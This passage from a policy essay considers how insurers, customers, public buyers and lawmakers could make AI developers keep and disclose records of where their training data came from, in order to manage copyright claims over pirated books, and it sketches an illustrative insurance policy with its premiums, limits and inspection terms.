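A developer can lose its cover over a false summary only if the summary is precise enough to be false. OpenAI says it collected some of its data "no later than 6 August 2026", and Anthropic says its crawlers "may be exposed to" many kinds of content. Statements this vague could hardly be wrong, so a developer could not lose its cover over them. Insurers would get more from a few exact statements, such as which versions of Common Crawl the developer used, or whether it trained on anything from LibGen. Anthropic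 made a statement of that kind in its settlement with authors, so developers can be exact when they have a reason to be.

The law may also lead insurers to ask less about provenance. They could ask on the application form only whether the developer has published the summaries that the law requires, and a "yes" would seem to answer the question of provenance. As in cyber insurance, an underwriter who demanded more would have to justify the request to a customer who could go to another insurer. There is no direct evidence yet that this will happen with training data, but it seems likely for small policies, whose premiums leave little money for checking.

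No statute required film producers to publish a list of their clips, so insurers and distributors set their own standard, as detailed as they needed. If the AI Act's template becomes the standard for training data, insurers will start from a document written for the general public that deliberately omits trade secrets.

An insurer can promise confidentiality, so it should get more information than the public sees, though perhaps not from every developer. According to Popular AI, xAI argues in its appeal that competitors could use an incomplete list of its sources to decide which data to gather for their own models. A company that believes this will be reluctant to give the full list to an underwriter who may also insure those competitors. If the court accepts the argument, developers will have a stronger excuse for refusing insurers as well as the state.

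## How could insurance be arranged so that it produced records?

A developer can refuse to show an underwriter its data sources as long as it can do business without insurance. Film producers need insurance because distributors turn away uninsured films. Insurance would produce provenance records only if somebody the developer depends on, such as its customers, required cover for training-data claims and insurers refused that cover to developers without records. Developers would go without cover if customers didn't require it, and would buy from whichever insurer asked the fewest questions if insurers didn't require records.

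A customer's demand for records can matter far more to a developer than a premium discount. In the earlier example, a small company's records cost $15 million and cut its chance of a large loss from 10% to 4%. If its customers want $10 million of cover, the records reduce the fair premium from $1 million to $400,000, a saving of only $600,000. But if the company earns $18 million a year in profit from large customers, and all of them require a certificate that only developers with such records can get, it will pay for the records to keep those customers.

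### Who could insist on cover

| Who | What they could refuse | Could they insist? | Would they want to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large business customers | A sales contract | Yes, with small and midsize developers | Yes for infringing output, less so for training |
| Cloud platforms | A place in their model catalogues | Yes, except with the most popular developers | Doubtful, since they also build models |
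| Investors | Money | Yes, while a developer is young | Sometimes, but they can ask for the records directly |
| Public buyers | A government contract | Yes | Some already require cover for other technology risks |
| Lawmakers | Permission to sell | Yes, with everyone | No disclosure law described earlier requires insurance |

Large businesses have already started requiring suppliers to insure against AI risks. *Covering AI* (Dawson, 2026) quotes a Fortune 100 company's contract that requires the supplier's insurance to include copyright infringement, in amounts that satisfy the customer. Such contracts often call for more than 10 million per claim. One AI video company with revenue of about $200 million had to show that it was covered for infringing output. Dawson works for Armilla, which sells this insurance and mostly hears from companies that need it, so the clauses may be rarer than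 the article suggests.

These clauses mostly concern output, because a customer that publishes an infringing picture can be sued over it, while authors who object to a pirated library sue the developer. A policy that excluded training-data claims would therefore satisfy many customers, and its insurer would have no reason to ask about sources. To produce records, the clause would have to mention claims over how the developer acquired and used its data, and require the insurer to review the sources. Such cover is at least conceivable, since The Global Legal Post's *GCs advised to consider AI insurance* reports that, according to the research firm Gartner, AI insurance can extend to infringement related to model training.

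Customers could also require records directly from developers, by contract. Some contracts that Dawson describes give the customer access to training data and decision logs for two years after the contract ends. National Law Review recommends that customers require developers to disclose their categories of training data. But a retailer buying a chatbot probably employs nobody who could read a training log, and a hundred customers would each have to repeat work that one insurer could do for all of them. Smaller customers may not get such terms. EPIC (2026), an insurance broker, warns that AI suppliers often sell "as is", and that a poor contract leaves the customer unable to see what data a system uses.

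Cloud platforms are the closest equivalent to film distributors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models, and a small developer left out of their catalogues would lose much of its market. However, a platform would find it awkward to demand that other developers provide records it did not keep for its own models. Microsoft has promised to defend business users of its Azure OpenAI service, which gives those users less reason to ask for more. It isn't publicly known whether any platform requires insurance from the developers it lists.

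Investors can refuse to fund a developer when it is young, needs money most and has trained the fewest models. Tomei and colleagues count investors' due diligence as one of four ways for markets to govern AI, alongside insurance, auditing and procurement. But an investor who puts $20 million into a company can lose only that much, even if the company faces a $1.5 billion claim, and may gain many times the investment if the company's model succeeds. Investors kept funding Anthropic during and after its lawsuit with authors.

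### Public buyers already have the paperwork

Public agencies routinely make technology suppliers carry insurance. A contract published by the City of Santa Ana, California, requires at least $2 million of cyber cover that includes copyright infringement, and entitles the city to the benefit of any higher limit the supplier has. Auburn University's *Insurance Guidelines for Technology Products & Services* recommends that suppliers meet minimum limits before starting work.

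Many agencies copy such terms from shared manuals, so a single edit could reach many contracts. One of these manuals, Alliant's *Insurance Requirements in Contracts* (2026), offers general guidelines that no agency has to follow. PRISM, which pools insurance for public agencies, reports that the 2026 edition gives more attention to AI and warns about exclusions for generative AI. Its examples are a lawyer who writes briefs with ChatGPT, discrimination in hiring, and chatbots that give customers wrong information, and none concerns training data.

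Agencies have also cooperated on AI contracts through a coalition of more than 150 local, county and state agencies, led by San José, which published standard AI clauses and a fact sheet for suppliers to complete (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Either could easily include a line about training-data insurance, but suppliers may resist. In another case the Carnegie Endowment reports, a company selling translation software refused to tell an agency how accurate the software was, calling the figure proprietary, although the agency needed it to compare bids.

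The federal government has more influence over the leading developers. In June 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, proposed a contract clause for language models. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, explain that contractors would have to pass the clause's requirements down to the model's developer or obtain a signed confirmation that the developer complies. Contractors would have 72 hours to report a known breach. A clause could extend an obligation to insure training data to developers in the same way.

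However, the clause as Letson and colleagues summarise it does not require insurance or proof of rights to training data. It lets contractors withhold trade secrets, and it mentions the choice of training data only as a possible source of political bias. The same government told a court in September that training is generally fair use, so it is unlikely to start demanding proof of licences.

### A model policy

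Suppose a customer does insist, and a developer with $50 million in assets applies for $100 million of training-data cover with a retention of $1 million. The terms below are illustrative, and no insurer appears to sell such a policy.

The policy covers only models trained after January 1, 2027, on data that the developer has recorded since then, so the developer doesn't have to investigate its past. A developer could try to evade the start date by copying an old library into a new folder and recording the date of the copy. The policy should therefore use the date the text first reached the company from outside. The insurer could also supply hashes of known pirated files for the developer's software to compare with hashes of its own files. The comparison has to use the raw files, because deleting a page header changes the hash. It would still miss a different edition of the same book.

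Before training starts, an officer of the developer would sign a list giving each data source, its date, how the developer obtained it and the legal basis for using it. The officer would also answer specific questions, such as whether the developer holds any files from LibGen. Both would help the insurer tell careful applicants from careless ones. A developer could get around this by describing the data too vaguely for any statement to be false, or by adding a source after signing. The list should therefore name dataset versions and websites, and the developer should report each new source before training on it. Advance notice is a familiar contract term. For example, the government's proposed clause would require contractors to give agencies 30 days' notice before replacing a language model.

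The insurer can inspect files during the policy and for several years after it ends. The two years of access in Dawson's contracts would be too short, because US copyright owners generally have three years to sue, and many courts count from the day they discovered the copying. The fair premium for a documented developer would be about $4 million, and checking 3,000 books at the earlier estimate of $31 each would cost about 2% of that. A dishonest developer could show the inspector a clean copy of its library. The inspector could compare the size of the listed files with the amount of text in the training logs, although training repeatedly on the same text would hide a gap. The inspector could also check storage bills and download records, which would be harder to explain away.

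Claims over a source missing from the list have a much lower limit, say $5 million. Suppose checking and listing a group of small datasets costs $1 million, and there is a 5% chance that one of them leads to a $50 million claim. If the policy covered listed and unlisted data equally, the developer would gain almost nothing from this work. With the lower limit, it would have to pay $45 million of that claim, an average cost of $2.25 million, so listing the datasets is worthwhile. Developers would be tempted to list "the web" to get full cover for everything, which is another reason to require them to name each source.

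An insurer could offer a premium credit for verified records. In the earlier example, the credit would be worth $6 million on a $100 million policy, and the company would save another $3 million on its own expected losses, but its records cost $15 million. Real credits might be even smaller. Trout reports that errors-and-omissions insurance for technology companies typically costs 0.3% to 3% of the limit. At those rates, $100 million of cover would cost at most $3 million, and the credit could not exceed that. The credit would mainly reward developers whose records are cheap. The insurer could pay the credit as a refund after an inspection, so that a developer couldn't collect it and then neglect its records.

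The developer loses its cover if the signed statement is materially false. Executives could protect themselves by not asking what their engineers downloaded, so the officer should have to question the staff who collected the data, and a lie by any of them should be treated as the developer's. Cancelling the cover would also hurt the authors, as noted earlier. The insurer could instead pay them up to $5 million and recover the money from the developer, much as car insurers in many countries must pay an injured person even if the driver lied to get the policy. California legislators might have to allow these payments as an exception to the rule against insuring wilful acts.

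The table shows how the policy would respond to four claims if each work cost $3,000.

| What happened | Total claim | Insurer pays | Developer owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listed archive sold 10,000 articles it did not own | $30 million | $29 million | $1 million |
| An unlisted dataset contained 5,000 mislabelled books | $15 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| A model trained in 2025 used 5,000 pirated books | $15 million | Nothing | $15 million |
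| The officer denied having a pirate library, and 5,000 of its books went into a new model | $15 million | $5 million to the authors, then recovers it | $15 million |

These terms work best for mistakes about ownership. They don't solve the problem of fair use, because most large developers rely on it and one court ruling could decide the question for all of them. An insurer could cover only the legal costs of a fair use defence, up to a fixed amount. MediaPro made a related promise to documentary makers in 2007. Developers relying on fair use would still have to list their sources, but they might not think such limited cover was worth the effort.

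### Compulsory cover and a mutual

If no customer requires developers to insure, a law could. Trout argues that the design of such a law matters more than the requirement itself. A broad rule might make many AI companies buy about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, with exclusions allowed. Trout expects that insurers would underprice this cover to win business and wait for claims before studying the risk, and that the largest developers would meet the requirement through captive insurers.

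Trout's preferred alternative would apply only to the few companies building the most advanced models, and only to specified catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. Each company would need $2 billion or more of cover. It couldn't use a subsidiary that insured only its parent, and the insurer would need a high financial rating. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that they would charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover and would mostly refuse to sell much more than $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make existing insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers didn't. The US nuclear power industry has both a mutual insurer and a group of insurers that provide cover jointly.

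Copyright fits this plan poorly because the plan leaves out small, frequent harms. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement would fall within a $2 billion limit, but it isn't the kind of catastrophe Trout has in mind.

A copyright mutual would also have trouble spreading the risk. If six developers shared losses equally and one owed $1.5 billion for pirated books, each would pay $250 million. The other five would have a strong reason to inspect that member's data beforehand, because without inspection, sharing losses would make piracy cheaper for whoever did it. But if a court rejected fair use, all six would owe money at the same time, and the mutual would have only their own money to pay with. Members would also have to show their sources to an insurer run by their competitors, and xAI is already fighting California over much less disclosure.

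A larger problem is that Trout's plan applies to the wrong companies for this purpose. As in the earlier example, compulsory cover would mainly change the choices of developers too small to pay a large claim. Barring captives also matters less here, because a rich company that insures itself still pays for its own piracy. A copyright rule might require developers to show that they could pay a claim, as petrol station owners had to for leaks, and combine this with the risk-based prices that worked in Michigan.

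*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for certain applications. It would tighten the law for AI agents and cyber risks, and possibly relax it for technologies that prove safer, such as future self-driving cars. Strict liability would add little to copyright law, which already imposes it, and a duty to insure certain applications would often fall on the company using a model instead of the company that trained it.

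Tomei and colleagues report that the legal scholar Anat Lior has argued for building on existing kinds of insurance instead of inventing AI policies. For training data, that could mean adding provenance questions to the errors-and-omissions forms that developers already complete. This would be the quickest change, but insurers are adding AI exclusions to those policies. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article published by the OECD, likewise recommends that insurers copy cyber insurance, with questionnaires, required safeguards and lower premiums. Cyber insurance led more companies to adopt some precautions, but insurers rarely checked the answers on the questionnaires.

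### Allen's four steps

In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the think tank CSIS, Allen (2026) proposes four government measures to make AI insurance easier to buy. The measures are meant to speed up AI adoption, and better records would be a side effect.

One measure is an incident database at NIST, the US standards agency. It would help insurers estimate losses from faulty AI systems, but it would add less for training data because copyright lawsuits are already public. Another is a working group of federal and state officials under the NAIC. This could be the most useful of the four measures if the group wrote a standard list of provenance questions. If regulators required every insurer to use the list, an underwriter who asked those questions would no longer lose customers to a rival with a shorter form.

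Allen also proposes a government backstop, introduced in stages and modelled on the Price-Anderson Act. Under that law, US nuclear operators buy private insurance and share a further layer of losses among themselves, and Congress decides what happens beyond that. If the government paid copyright losses above a certain level, developers would have less reason to be careful, unless only those with audited records were covered. Taxpayers might also object to covering claims over pirated books.

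The remaining measure is to license independent organisations that verify AI systems. Such an organisation could inspect a developer's data once and give the result to several insurers, spreading the cost among them. Its licence would have to cover data rights, since an organisation set up to test safety could approve a model without looking at any contracts.

### Rules and licences that need no insurer

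Lawmakers could instead require every commercial developer to keep a work-level record and show it to a regulator on request. This would reach companies that can pay their own losses and would not depend on insurers being willing to cover the risk. The record would be confidential, so it could contain much more than the EU's public summary. But the regulator might not check it. The EU's AI Office does not plan to check training data work by work, and it loses no money if a list is wrong, whereas an insurer could lose up to the policy limit. A law could require the record and leave insurers to inspect it, but they would inspect only the records of developers that bought insurance.

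Licensing schemes can also produce records. In the United States, music streaming services can take a single licence to reproduce songs, and they report what they played so that a central body can pay the owners. If AI developers paid for each work they used, they would need to count the works. A developer that paid a flat fee to use the whole collection would have no reason to list what it took.

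A licence also reduces the loss itself, whereas insurance only pays for it afterwards. But developers would need licences for books, images, news and code, perhaps in several countries, and some owners would refuse. Courts would still have to decide whether developers needed permission at all, because few developers would pay for material they could legally use for free.

### What it would cost, and who would pay

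Small companies would find compulsory cover hardest to afford. Trout's insurers mentioned premiums of 6% to 10% of the limit for a new AI risk, so even a $10 million policy would cost $600,000 to $1 million a year. Tech Policy Press similarly argues that small European companies would be at a disadvantage if AI cover became unaffordable. The best response is to base the required limit on revenue and exempt the smallest firms. A company that only fine-tunes another developer's model could document the data it added and rely on the original developer's certificate for the rest.

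Insurance would also make some developers more attractive to sue. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, an undated memo, summarises an older argument that claimants and courts change their behaviour once they know a defendant is insured. A start-up with no money is rarely worth suing, but one with a $10 million policy might be. This would help writers whose books the start-up copied, who might otherwise get nothing, but it would raise premiums for careful companies that had to defend weak claims.

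Open-weight models, which anyone can download, create a different problem, because a university that gives its model away has no sales revenue to pay a premium and no customers demanding a certificate. Yet some of the best record-keepers are groups that publish their models for research. The Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus had the highest transparency grade among the summaries compared earlier, and the Common Pile's creators published their whole collection. A mandate could exempt non-commercial developers that publish their sources and require cover only from companies that sell products built on the models. Those companies might then avoid open models whose history they could not document. This would harm openness, though mainly by discouraging the use of models with poor records.

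If insurers accepted only licensed data, they would favour large companies, which can buy licences that small ones can't afford. Insurers can avoid this by asking for the legal basis of each source and accepting a reasoned fair use opinion, or by offering limited cover where the law is unsettled. This approach is weaker for AI developers than it was for documentary makers, whose fair use defence was safer. Collective licences at prices linked to revenue would help small developers more.

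Schwarcz and Wolff's study of cyber insurance gives good reason to expect box-ticking. Developers could hire firms to produce lists that look complete, and insurers with small premiums might file them unread. Exact questions make a false answer easier to prove, and the lower limit for unlisted sources gives the developer a reason to make its list complete. But those terms only influence companies that expect claims. To learn whether the system worked, somebody would still have to inspect a few developers every year and publish how many lists were wrong, without naming the companies.

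Developers might also train in countries with looser copyright rules. Location already affects copyright claims, as Getty found in its British case against Stability AI. A requirement would be harder to avoid if it applied to selling a model rather than training it. A bank in New York can ask for the same certificate whether the supplier trained its model in Texas or Singapore, and California's disclosure law likewise applies to models offered to people in the state. A developer willing to give up those customers could still avoid the requirement, and its model might reach them anyway as a free download.
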